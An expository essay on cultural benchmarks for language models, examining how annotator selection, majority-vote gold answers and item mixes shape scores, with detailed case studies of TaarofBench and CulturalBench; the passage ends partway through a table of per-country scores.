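# Cultural datasets for evaluating AI models: whom they represent and how selection biases their scores

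## What a cultural benchmark measures and what its score claims

A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how well a large language model knows or follows the customs of a people. Large language models ("models" for short) are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and hold conversations. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *BLEnD* that much of this text is English and reflects Western life. Researchers build cultural benchmarks largely to find out how poorly models trained on such text serve people from other cultures.

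An item is a single question or scenario in a benchmark. For one item in *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked models what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats. The model picks from four options, including a book and a packet of tissues. The tissues are the gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. A visitor who doesn't know the custom might move the packet and sit down, so the item tests practical knowledge.

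Some cultural benchmarks test things other than facts of this kind. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmarks by whether they treat culture as knowledge (foods, holidays), as preference (shared attitudes, often taken from surveys), as dynamics (what people do with language in a particular situation) or as bias (stereotypes in a model's output). It finds that most of the prominent ones rely on knowledge and preference.

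One correct answer about tissues supports only a narrow claim about what a model knows of one custom. But the percentage of correct answers on a few dozen such questions usually has a much broader label, such as "knowledge of Singaporean culture". A score has construct validity if it measures what its label describes.

### How builders make one

The details differ, but most builders take roughly these steps.

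1. They choose a proxy for culture: the label, usually a country or a language, that stands in for a cultural group. CulturalBench covers 45 countries and regions, BLEnD 16.
2. They choose domains, the areas of life that the items cover. Myung and colleagues fixed six in advance: food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work life. Chiu and colleagues let contributors think up whatever seemed telling about their own culture, and sorted the results into 17 topics afterwards.
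3. They write the items. For CulturalBench a contributor described a scenario from personal experience, an AI helper turned it into a four-option question, and the contributor could then revise it to make it harder for a model. An item is natively written if its author composed it in the language and setting under test; many items are translations instead.
4. They collect answers from annotators, the people who write, answer or check items. CulturalBench and BLEnD both took five annotators per question as their norm.
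5. They settle the gold answer. In CulturalBench it is any option that at least four of the five annotators chose. BLEnD's builders kept every valid answer, with a count of its votes.
6. They filter. A majority filter keeps an item only if most annotators gave the same answer. Adversarial filtering keeps only the items that chosen models answered badly.
7. They score. Multiple-choice answers need only a count. Free text needs either a matching rule or a model judge, which is a second language model that decides whether an answer agrees with the gold answer.

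A community-curated benchmark follows much the same steps as other benchmarks, but members of the culture decide what to ask and which answers count as correct.

### Four gaps between a dataset and a culture

The people a benchmark's builders ask may not represent the whole group. Five annotators cannot cover a country's within-culture diversity, the ways customs differ among members of one group by region, religion, class, caste, gender, generation, or between town and countryside. Recruiting through Prolific, an online platform for paid tasks, narrows the pool further by leaving out people who don't do such work. Chiu and colleagues found their checkers there, and Myung and colleagues used it for half of their countries and regions.

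The choice of proxy for culture also affects the score. BLEnD has separate questions for South and North Korea, although both use Korean, and GPT-4's scores for the two differed by 31.63 points. A builder who used language as the proxy would have averaged them into one score for "Korean culture".

What the builders asked about also differs from what people actually do. Contributors to CulturalBench chose their own subjects, and 38.9% of the Italian items (14 questions) concerned food, while 23.8% of the Israeli items (10 questions) concerned religion. These shares may reflect what Italians and Israelis care about, but they may equally reflect what comes to mind when a researcher asks a person for something typical of home. With so few questions, a few contributors with other interests would have changed the shares noticeably.

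Another gap between what a benchmark measures and what its score is taken to show arises when members of the group disagree, because the builders must decide whose answer counts. The items left after filtering also may not resemble those people wrote. A majority filter removes customs on which people disagree, while adversarial filtering lowers the scores of the models used as the filter. Both cause item selection bias, a shift in scores that comes from which items the builders wrote or kept rather than from the model's knowledge.

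### One gold answer for a group that differs

Suppose 60% of a group follows one custom and 40% follows another, but the gold answer includes only the more common one. A model that describes the less common custom is marked wrong, even though its answer is true for 40% of the group.

Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) say in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* that a good answer about breakfast in India should contrast the parathas of the north with the idli and dosa of the south. If a benchmark accepts only "paratha", a model that answers "idli" gets no credit.

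A more serious problem than the lost point is that the highest score goes to a model whose answers leave out the minority altogether. Over many items with a 60/40 split, a model that always names the majority custom scores 100%. A model that gives each custom as often as people follow it scores 60%, as does a randomly chosen member of the group who answers from their own life.

Real splits come close to this. In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.16 out of five votes, or 63.2%. With so few voters, the answer key can record the minority's custom. If five people are drawn at random from a group split 60/40, the custom of the 40% wins a majority about 32% of the time.

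If an item asks what people *usually* do, the majority custom is the right answer, but this changes what the score means. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which compared ten models with human respondents, says that a higher score against a consensus key shows closer agreement with the majority and should not be read as better cultural knowledge. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) faults the metric itself because plain accuracy allows only one correct answer and penalises valid variation.

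For its short-answer questions, BLEnD uses a looser answer key that accepts any answer an annotator gave. This credits minority customs, but an answer that only one annotator gave gets the same credit as one that all five gave, so the score doesn't show whether the model can tell a common custom from a rare one.

### How the mix of items moves the score

The choice of domains has an effect that simple arithmetic can show. Write w(d) for the share of a benchmark's items that fall in domain d, and a(d) for the model's accuracy on those items. The overall score S is the weighted mean:

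S = Σ w(d) × a(d), summed over all domains d

For a given set of items and answer key, the accuracies depend on the model, but the benchmark's builder chooses the weights w. A different choice of w can therefore change S even when the model stays the same.

BLEnD provides real weights. Its short-answer part has the same 500 questions for every country, 92 of which (18.4%) concern holidays and leisure, but the number of multiple-choice items varies by country. Iran has 3,699, of which 2,135 (57.7%) fall under holidays, while the United Kingdom has 2,167, of which 427 (19.7%) do. Suppose two models have the same accuracies for both countries and are scored by a plain average over the items.

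| | Accuracy on holidays | Accuracy elsewhere | Score with Iran's mix | Score with the UK's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 80% | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Model B | 70% | 65% | 67.9% | 66.0% |

Model A scores 11 points higher on British culture than on Iranian culture, although by construction it is equally good at both. Model B scores higher than Model A on Iran and lower on the United Kingdom. The effect depends on accuracy varying across domains, because a model with the same a(d) in every domain gets the same S under any weights.

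*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured how much the mix of subjects changes the scores of actual models. It pooled existing test questions, some cultural but many not, and drew 1,000-question sets from the pool under four subject mixes, repeating the process a hundred times. A model's average score moved by 3.39 points between mixes in English and by 4.95 points in Korean, and the largest shift was 7.25 points. The leaderboard kept its broad order, but about half of the comparisons of a model's rank under two mixes showed a significant difference. Shifts of this size can easily reverse a lead of two or three points, though not a lead of thirty.

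Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, use the same weighted mean and ask when it can be trusted as a summary. For each of 19 general-purpose benchmarks, they grouped similar questions into subdomains and computed how evenly a model's performance spread across them. They then removed some of the over-represented questions. This changed accuracy by statistically significant amounts where performance had been uneven, but had little effect where it had been even.

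Giving every domain the same weight is also a choice of w, so it isn't neutral. In *Dual Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents with no cultural content, switching from equal weight per item to equal weight per domain moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth place to second, while GPT 6 Astra stayed first. *Dual Exam* does not claim that the changes in rank are statistically significant. Dev and colleagues argue that evaluators should set the weights deliberately, because religion or ritual matters more in some cultures than in others. That seems right, but it leaves open who should judge how much a domain matters in a given culture, such as religion in Iran.

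However, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, found that rankings can hold when scores change. The make-up of the test could move a score by more than a fifth of the scale, but the order of the models stayed largely the same, with some movement in the middle. Its models were far apart, so a ranking of clearly different models may well hold even if a change in w moves their scores. A sentence such as "the model scored 74% on British culture" still means little unless the mix of items is reported with it.

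### Culture as a list and culture as practice

Doing this arithmetic means assuming that a culture is made up of countable parts. Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether it is, and much of the criticism of cultural benchmarks draws on their dispute.

Ward Goodenough's view of culture gives the strongest support for a benchmark, though Geertz (1973) quotes it in *The Interpretation of Cultures* in order to reject it. Goodenough defines a society's culture as "whatever it is one has to know or believe" in order to act acceptably among its members. On this view, describing a culture means writing out its rules, and it makes sense to build an exam on them.

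Franz Boas had already given reasons to doubt that a list of customs could be understood on its own. According to EBSCO's *Boas Publishes The Mind of Primitive Man*, he argued in 1911 that a culture should be seen in its own historical context and not ranked on a scale from primitive to civilised. In *Boas on the Limitations of the Comparative Method*, he also pointed to findings that peoples readily adopt some cultural elements and reject others, which would mean that any list of a people's customs goes out of date.

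Clifford Geertz objected that a list of traits leaves out meaning. He took culture to be "webs of significance" that people themselves have spun, and illustrated the problem with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Three boys contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch, one to wink at a friend, and one to make fun of the wink. A camera would record the same movement three times, and only someone who understands the situation can tell which is which. Similarly, a person may have left the tissue packet on an empty seat to claim it, or may have forgotten the packet there. In a passage that Cultural Studies Now (2017) reproduces, Geertz calls cultural analysis intrinsically incomplete, and names "turning it into traits and counting it" as one way of escaping that fact.

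Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, apply a later version of this view to language models. They argue that people make culture through their dealings with one another, so it keeps changing while a benchmark stays fixed, and no account of it is a single ground truth. They suggest that much of the work now called testing cultural competence would be better described as localisation, which means fitting a product to a particular set of users. Dev and colleagues keep the countable list for practical reasons, but concede that members of a community contest its norms and that a test which rewards following the dominant ones may help maintain an oppressive order.

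The tissue item is still useful, because a model that fails it lacks knowledge that would help a visitor to Singapore. The anthropological objection applies much more strongly to high scores than to low ones, because a model can recall every custom on the list and still misread the situation in which somebody follows one.

### What people do with the scores

Chiu and colleagues describe their benchmark as a measure of progress towards models that are helpful across cultures, and a developer whose model gains ten points can present the gain as such progress. Scores also influence how models are developed, in what Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a feedback loop between benchmarks and model development. Oh and colleagues make the same point about evaluation across cultures. Dev and colleagues at Google Research want developers to use a weak result to decide what data or method changes a model needs.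 They also worry that users will take a high score as a guarantee that a system suits their own setting.

Such a loop favors heavily weighted domains, because under the formula a ten-point gain in one domain raises S by ten times that domain's weight. On BLEnD's Iranian multiple-choice items, a ten-point gain on holidays raises the overall score by 5.8 points. The same gain on family life, which has 50 of the 3,699 items, raises it by about 0.14. A team training for the overall score would therefore do well to work on holidays and neglect family life. Where Iranians differ, it would do best to teach the model only the answer in the key.

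## TaarofBench: one Persian politeness custom as 450 scenarios

Taarof is a Persian custom of ritual politeness in which people offer things they may not want to give, refuse things they would like to have, and insist. At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A passenger who says thank you and gets out has made a mistake, because the offer is a courtesy and the polite reply is to insist on paying.

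Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built a benchmark called TaarofBench out of exchanges like this one. In each of its 450 short role-plays, the model has to write what it would say next. The tissue-packet item in CulturalBench only requires recalling a fact, but in taarof the right reply depends on who is speaking to whom. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. A chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional drink to a meeting should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful.

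### From written sources to 450 scenarios

Every scenario has six parts: the place, the user's role, the model's role, some background, the user's opening words and the expected behaviour. The model receives the first five and writes a single reply. The sixth is the gold answer, which is a rule rather than a specific phrase. In the scenario about the boss's coffee, the rule is to decline politely before accepting.

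Sadr and colleagues took their rules from 15 academic and cultural references, in which they identified 30 types of taarof. They wrote scenarios based on these types and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write two variations on each. In one variation, a friend offering to pay the restaurant bill became a roommate offering to pay for popcorn at the cinema, while the rule (insist on paying) stayed the same. Five native Persian speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and the social sciences then reviewed the originals and the variations.

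The paper's main text gives the number of originals as 100, which would make only 300 scenarios with the variations, but an appendix gives 150, which makes 450. The appendix is almost certainly right, because Sadr and colleagues later split the scenarios into 345 for training and 105 for testing, keeping each original together with its variations, and both numbers are divisible by three.

GPT-4 wrote two thirds of the benchmark. Some scenarios are odd for Iran, regardless of who wrote them. In one, a professor at an Iranian university invites students to a Thanksgiving dinner. The variations also add less information than the same number of unrelated scenarios would. A model that insists on paying in a restaurant will probably also insist at the cinema, so the precision of a score on the 450 scenarios is closer to that of a score on 150.

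The scenarios cover 12 topics, including payment, gifts, compliments, invitations and requests, and more than half have a casual setting. About 70% call for taarof, and in the other 30% it would be out of place. In one of the latter, a branch manager hands an honoured guest a souvenir at a gala dinner, and refusing it would look disrespectful.

GPT-4 also judges the replies. It is given the scenario, the reply and the rule, and answers yes or no to whether the reply meets the rule. Sadr and colleagues labelled 50 replies by hand, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 47 (94%). That is accurate enough to tell a score of 40% from one of 80%, but GPT-4 can still make odd decisions. In one scenario a grandfather offers his grandchild the front seat of the car, and the rule is to give the better seat to the senior person. Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, asked to sit in the back to look at the countryside,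 and GPT-4 failed the reply. It passed a retrained version that asked to sit in the back so as not to take the grandfather's seat. Both replies leave the front seat to the grandfather, and the excuse about the view is arguably more tactful.

Persian may be a hard language for model judges in general. *TARAZ* (2026) tested 15 models on three sets of short-answer questions about Persian culture and found that a measure of similarity in meaning agreed with human markers more closely than model judges did.

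### Scores for models and for people

Sadr and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people. Eleven were native Persian speakers, 11 were heritage speakers (people who typically learned the language from their family while growing up abroad) and 11 were non-Iranians.

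| | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

In scenarios that called for taarof, the models did about as well as people who had not grown up with it. They were mostly too direct, accepting offers at once, thanking people for compliments and making requests outright. They did worst on requests and compliments and best on gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also calls for refusing a gift at first.

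An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met the rule in scenarios that called for taarof. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites taarof as a reminder to consider construct validity, since a good score on a Western politeness scale does not mean that the behaviour is appropriate everywhere.

The models also treated men and women differently. Sadr and colleagues made 110 pairs of scenarios in which only the gender changed and the rule stayed the same. GPT-4o followed the rule 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men, and Claude did so 46.4% and 32.7% of the time. Some replies followed the rule but justified it with a gender stereotype. At dinner with a female friend, GPT-4o insisted on paying and explained that it was customary for the man to cover the meal. The judge only checks whether the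 reply meets the rule, so a reply like this can still be scored as correct.

These scores describe five models from 2024, which their makers have since replaced. The scores are also noisier than their decimal places imply. Llama 3 scored 41.7% on all the scenarios that call for taarof, but 39.4% on those in the training set and 37.2% on those in the test set. In a single run, the overall score would fall between the other two. The figures most likely come from separate runs, in which the model worded its replies differently.

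### The same model in English and in Persian

Those scores come from prompts in English. When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those that called for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0.

Translating a prompt adds no information about taarof, so DeepSeek must already have had much of the knowledge it needed when it scored 36.6%. It replied as an English speaker might, even though the prompt set the scene in Iran. When the researchers deleted the mention of Iran, the three larger models' scores barely changed, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5. Llama 3 also had unused knowledge of taarof. With 12 worked examples in the prompt, its score on the test scenarios that call for taarof rose from 37.2% to 57.6%.

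It is hard, then, to give DeepSeek a single score on taarof. It gets 69% right in Persian and 37% in English, so it would serve an Iranian writing in Persian better than an English speaker preparing for a first dinner with Iranian in-laws. Either figure could correctly be reported as its "understanding of taarof". The human scores don't help to choose between them, because Sadr and colleagues report those only for the English condition, and native speakers might well use more taarof in Persian than in English.

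Prompting in Persian does not always improve chatbots' answers. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight prompts on that subject, and found the English answers more complete and better grounded in fact than the Persian ones. On TaarofBench, Persian prompts probably cue the models to follow Persian manners, which the answer key counts as correct. Further training on Persian text did not have the same effect, since Dorna scored 40.7% in English, slightly below the plain Llama 3.

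### How the mix of scenarios decides which model leads

The weighted-score formula applies directly to TaarofBench, with two domains: scenarios that call for taarof and scenarios where it is out of place. Sadr and colleagues retrained Llama 3 in two ways, which gives a real pair of models to compare. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate good replies. Preference optimisation gives it a good and a bad reply to the same scenario and pushes it towards the good one. These are the results on the 105 test scenarios:

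| | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before retraining | 37.17% | 62.96% | 43.80% |
| Supervised version | 58.97% | 77.77% | 63.80% |
| Preference-optimised version | 79.48% | 70.37% | 77.14% |

The preference-optimised version leads by more than 13 points overall, although it does worse where taarof is out of place. It can afford to, because 78 of the 105 scenarios (about 74%) call for taarof. Write p for that share. The preference-optimised version is 20.51 points better on the first kind of scenario and 7.40 points worse on the second, so its overall lead is

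lead = 20.51p − 7.40(1 − p)

which is zero when p is about 0.265. With an even split it would still be ahead, by 74.9% to 68.4%. If fewer than about 26.5% of the scenarios called for taarof, the supervised version would win, and at 10% it would do so by 75.9% to 71.3%.

The 74% does not measure how often ordinary Iranian conversations call for taarof, and Sadr and colleagues give no estimate of this. For a chatbot that mostly answers questions, the share of conversations calling for taarof could easily be below a quarter. The overall score would be a poor guide for a developer choosing between the two versions for that job.

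I would not lean on this particular reversal, though.

Of the 27 scenarios where taarof is out of place, the supervised version got 21 right and the preference-optimised version got 19. Those 27 scenarios come from only nine originals. If the preference-optimised version had got two more right, it would have led under any mix that included some scenarios where taarof is expected.

*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) provides a stronger example. It includes two statements for each of 81 Persian customs and beliefs, one in which somebody follows the custom and one in which somebody breaks it. Dorna2, a Persian-trained version of Llama 3.1, accepted 91% of the proper statements but rejected only 30% of the violations. Plain Llama 3.1 accepted 63% and rejected 73%. With equal numbers of both kinds, Llama 3.1 scores higher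 overall, 68% to 60.5%. Dorna2 would have scored higher if more than about 61% of the statements had described proper behaviour. An even split doesn't match any true proportion either, but it prevents a model that accepts every statement from scoring above 50%.

The mix of scenarios also determines how far the models seem to trail people. Where taarof was out of place, the best model scored 93%, slightly above native speakers' 90.9%, and the weakest scored 76%, about 15 points below them. Where taarof was called for, every model trailed native speakers by at least 40 points.

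### Whose taarof the gold answers record

Where taarof was called for, native speakers' replies matched the answer key 81.8% of the time. Sadr and colleagues treat this figure as a ceiling for models and as support for the annotations. But some of the mismatched replies may come from Iranians who would not use taarof in that situation, and others may be due to errors in the key.

A rough check of the published figures suggests that most native speakers may have disagreed with the answer key on at least two scenarios. Eleven speakers answered 30 scenarios each, giving 330 replies, and their scores fit 280 correct ones. Sadr and colleagues also report that the speakers agreed with one another 88.48% of the time, which fits 292 replies that matched the majority. They don't define this agreement figure, but if it uses the same right-or-wrong labels as the scores, 12 more replies matched the majority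 than matched the key. That is possible only if the majority sometimes went against the key. One scenario can account for at most 11 of the 12, so it must have happened on at least two. A model that replied as most native speakers did would lose the point on those scenarios.

One item shows how this could happen. A guest who is full has declined chocolate a couple of times, but the host won't accept a refusal. The correct response is to take the chocolate out of respect. But Sadr and colleagues' list of 30 types of taarof includes the advice that a guest may have to insist firmly on being full, and a guest who follows that advice fails the item.

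The choice of sources also matters. Of the 30 types, 12 cite either a single article from 2024 or the Cultural Atlas, an Australian online guide to national customs. Another comes from a doctoral thesis on writing a Persian romance novel for a global audience. People who write guides for outsiders have good reason to state a custom as a simple rule, and a benchmark built on such guides is likely to simplify the custom too. Some of the other sources do cover variation, including a thesis on how generation and gender affect taarof. Sadr and colleagues also cite research suggesting that Iranians may use more taarof with women. Their answer key nevertheless applies one rule per scenario to both men and women. They ask whether the models' gender gap distorts Iranian expectations or reflects a real asymmetry, but don't answer. If the asymmetry is real, the key is wrong for some of those 110 pairs.

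Sadr and colleagues chart the demographics of their human participants but break the scores down only by the three language groups. With just 11 native speakers, comparing young speakers with old ones, or speakers from Tehran with those from a village, would mean little anyway. The paper also does not report how anyone was recruited or how often the five reviewers disagreed. *PBBQ*, a Persian dataset on social bias by Farsi, Bali and colleagues, drew on anonymous questionnaires from 250 people. Sadr and colleagues could have used a survey of that size to ask which taarof rules people follow.

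The benchmark also uses "Persian" and "Iranian" almost interchangeably. The scenarios take place "in Iran", the norms are Persian, and the people who set the ceiling are native Persian speakers. Many Iranians have another first language, such as Azerbaijani or Kurdish, and many Persian speakers live in Afghanistan and Tajikistan. *APARSIN*, a benchmark for translation and sentiment analysis, covers 14 languages, dialects and accents within the Iranic family alone. Taarof may well be common to most groups in Iran, but TaarofBench has no data on this.

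Sadr and colleagues concede that the benchmark fixes the custom at one moment, risks oversimplifying it, and tests a single reply rather than a longer exchange. The last limitation matters because a guest may refuse food twice and accept on the third offer, as Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe, and a single reply cannot show whether a model would ever accept. Sadr and colleagues do not list differences among Iranians as a limitation.

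### What depth on one custom makes possible

Other Persian datasets cover more topics. PerCul has multiple-choice questions about short stories that involve Persian customs, and ELAB tests safety and fairness. *MELAC* (2025) added 19 datasets on subjects such as Iranian law, Persian idioms and university entrance exams. Sadr and colleagues note that neither PerCul nor ELAB deals with taarof. Sakhaeirad and colleagues include it, but as one of 81 concepts, each with a single pair of statements in the yes-or-no part.

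A pair of statements could not have supported most of the findings above. The gender difference for GPT-4o comes to 14 scenarios out of 110. With many scenarios on one custom, researchers can hold the custom fixed and change the language, the country or the gender of a speaker. They can also tell a model that doesn't know taarof from one that uses it even where it doesn't belong, which takes many scenarios that call for taarof and many that don't. Researchers have taken the same approach in other languages. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), a test of social interaction in Bangladesh, lists TaarofBench alongside a benchmark for levels of respect in Javanese.

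Covering one custom in depth also gives developers enough material to train on, though the results are mixed. After preference optimisation, Llama 3 scored 79.5% on scenarios that called for taarof, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The comparison favours the model, however, because it had trained on other scenarios written to the same rules, while the native speakers relied only on their own habits. Some of the sample replies it trained on also came from GPT-4, which then graded the test.

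*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that a set like this is too narrow to assess cultural alignment in general. That is true, but Sadr and colleagues named their benchmark after the custom, not the country, so they claim much less for its score than if they had labelled it "Iranian culture".

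## CulturalBench: keeping only the questions on which annotators agree

Unlike TaarofBench, which takes its answers from books and guides, CulturalBench takes them from annotators' votes. Five annotators from the same country answer each question, and Chiu and colleagues keep it only if at least four of them agree. CulturalBench is also far broader than TaarofBench, with 1,696 items on 45 countries and regions in its final version (an earlier version had 1,227).

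### From a remembered custom to a test item

Chiu and colleagues wanted diverse questions, so they gave contributors no list of topics and let them draw on their own experience. A fixed list leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. BLEnD's six domains don't include religion, for example, and the custom of saving a seat with a packet of tissues wouldn't fit easily into any of them.

Once the AI helper had turned a custom into a four-option question, the contributor tried it on a chatbot and revised it until the chatbot got it wrong. To make the benchmark challenging, Chiu and colleagues adapted this step from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Writing questions to make a model fail also lowers scores by itself. This effect matters even more for IndQA, a benchmark of Indian culture whose builders chose expert questions because models had answered them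 incorrectly.

The vote came last and was meant to make the benchmark robust. A contributor may misremember a custom or mistake a family habit for a national one, and the AI helper may garble the account. The vote is very good at catching such errors. If a custom is invented and the five annotators can only guess among the four options, the chance that at least four of them pick the invented answer is 1 in 64.

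### The same questions in two forms

Chiu and colleagues ask every question in two ways. CulturalBench-Easy is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. CulturalBench-Hard turns the options into four true-or-false statements. The model gets the point only if it judges all four correctly, so random guessing scores (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

People scored 92.4% on Hard. The models that Chiu and colleagues tested scored between 28.7% and 61.5%, with OpenAI's GPT-4o scoring highest. In the earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-4o scored 27.3 points lower on Hard than on Easy, although the questions were the same. In multiple choice, a model can compare the options and pick the most likely one without knowing whether the others are false.

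All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies differences. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability r, and its errors are independent, its Hard score is r⁴. A score of 61.5% then corresponds to getting 88.6% of the single judgements right, and the human score corresponds to 98.0%. So a gap of 31 points on the benchmark could come from a gap of about nine points on the individual statements. (Errors on the same question are probably related, so this is only a rough conversion.)

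The scores from 28.7% to 61.5% are out of date because they come from models that their makers have since replaced. In April 2026, *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* still quoted them as the range for the best frontier models. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for newer models. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 84.6% when it answered directly and 89.2% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 78.8% and 81.3%.

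These are almost certainly Easy scores, because *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 44.6% on Hard for the same Qwen model. One could report Qwen's "cultural knowledge" as either 81% or 45%, just as DeepSeek V3 had two defensible scores on taarof.

Both papers also tried to raise the scores. Ye and colleagues trained models to choose which language to reason in before answering, using only reasoning the models had produced themselves. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 78.2% to 81.6%, which suggests that the model already had some knowledge it didn't use when reasoning in its default language.

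Zeng and colleagues searched Wikipedia for concepts without a close counterpart in other languages, such as the Chinese *jianghu*, and generated training questions from them. Training on these questions raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's score on CulturalBench-Hard from 34.8% to 40.8%, but raised Qwen3-32B's by only 2.4 points. Some of the training questions asked for judgements about norms, so part of the gain may come from practice with the question format.

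*CultureForest* (2026), another benchmark, tested stronger models with a similar switch from multiple choice to separate judgements. GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 53%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 92% to 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 96% to 51%. Newer models have since overtaken all three and may do better, but the size of these drops suggests that the gap between CulturalBench's Easy and Hard versions was not just a weakness of 2024 models.

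### What a four-of-five rule does to a divided custom

The vote cannot distinguish a mistaken question from a good question about a custom on which people differ, because both produce split votes. A short calculation shows how often this matters. Assume that the five annotators are a random sample of the group, and that each gives one vote, for the custom they follow themselves. If a share p of the group follows a custom, the chance that it gets at least four votes is

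P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all five vote for it. The second is the chance that exactly four do, with five possibilities for who dissents. For a group divided between two customs, the rule has these results:

| Share following each custom | Kept, first custom is the gold answer | Kept, second custom is the gold answer | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 91.9% | under 0.1% | 8.1% |
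| 80% / 20% | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% |
| 70% / 30% | 52.8% | 3.1% | 44.1% |
| 60% / 40% | 33.7% | 8.7% | 57.6% |
| 50% / 50% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% |

The rule removes few questions about customs that nearly everyone follows and most questions about customs that divide the group evenly. But when a group is evenly divided, the vote still produces an "agreed" answer 37.5% of the time, and which half of the population that answer describes is random.

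The annotators' votes on the surviving items therefore overstate how widely people follow the customs. Suppose contributors proposed 100 items for each row of the table, or 500 in all. About 302 would survive, and the votes on those would match the gold answer 88% of the time, but on average only about 74% of the population would follow the custom that the gold answer records. The gap exists because the rule favours items on which the five annotators happened to agree more than the population does.

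Under the one-vote assumption, every remaining question has at least four matching votes out of five, so a human score calculated from those same votes could not fall below 80%. Scoring new annotators would give a fairer comparison with models.

Unlike the annotators in the calculation, some real annotators will vote for what they believe most people do, even if they do something else at home. More questions about divided customs would then pass the filter, with the majority's custom as the gold answer.

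Prolific recruits are not a random sample of a country either. Suppose half of a country's people live in cities, and 95% of them follow a custom that only 20% of villagers follow. A random sample of five people would approve the custom about 30% of the time, but five city-dwellers would approve it 98% of the time. The benchmark would then present an urban custom as a national one, based on near-perfect agreement among the annotators.

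Recruiting more annotators would solve only part of the problem. With 20 voters and the same 80% threshold (16 votes), an evenly split custom would pass just 1.2% of the time, which nearly eliminates false consensus. But a custom that 70% of people follow would also pass less often, 24% of the time instead of 53%. A bigger panel removes contested customs more reliably, which is a fault if the benchmark is meant to cover the culture as people live it. Keeping those customs requires a scoring method that records the disagreement.

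Keeping only the questions on which annotators agree could remove many of them. In BLEnD, the most popular answers averaged only 3.16 votes out of five. But BLEnD's annotators wrote free text, which splits votes more than choosing among four options does, so CulturalBench probably lost a smaller share of its questions than BLEnD would have under the same rule.

### Questions with several correct answers

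Chiu and colleagues found that models often fail on questions with more than one correct answer, such as which utensils the Chinese usually use. People in China use both chopsticks and spoons, the latter for soup among other things. On CulturalBench-Hard, a model has to accept every correct option, so one that accepts only chopsticks gets no credit. Chiu and colleagues attribute such failures to a tendency to overfit to a single answer.

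The annotators must have been free to choose several options on these items, because two answers with four votes each need eight votes from five people. Under a strict reading of the four-vote rule, the answer key can then treat a true statement as false, a risk the one-vote calculation leaves out. If all five choose chopsticks and only three choose spoons, chopsticks becomes the whole gold answer, and a model that also accepts spoons loses the point. An option that 70% of the group would choose misses the fourth vote about 47% of the time.

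Items like the one about utensils keep some variety in the benchmark, but only the kind found within one person's habits. The same person may use chopsticks for rice and a spoon for soup, so five annotators can easily agree on both. They agree much less easily when half of a country does one thing and half does another. An annotator who answers from personal experience will choose only one of the two, so the question will usually drop out.

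### About 38 questions per region

Dividing 1,696 items among 45 regions leaves about 38 for each. If a model answers 60% of 38 items correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 38) ≈ 0.156

or about 16 points in either direction. The model's accuracy on all the questions that contributors might have written about the region could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 76%. For two regions with scores near 60%, a difference of less than about 22 points could easily be chance. Even these margins are probably too narrow, because they treat the items as independent, and one contributor's questions may resemble each other.

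Comparing many regions makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. If a model's true accuracy were 60% in all 45 regions, its best and worst scores would still typically be about 35 points apart.

*CAReDiO* (2025), a paper on training models with cultural data, gives scores for 15 countries that show the problem in practice. The levels fit the Easy form. The percentages also reveal how few items each country has. All the scores for the United States are multiples of five, for example, which fits 20 items. These are six of the countries, with item counts worked out in this way:

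| | Items | GPT-5 | GPT-5's wrong answers | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 100% | 0 | 70.0% |
| Romania | 15 | 93.3% | 1 | 60.0% |
| Korea | 41 | 92.7% | 3 | 51.2% |
| Poland | 24 | 87.5% | 3 | 87.5% |
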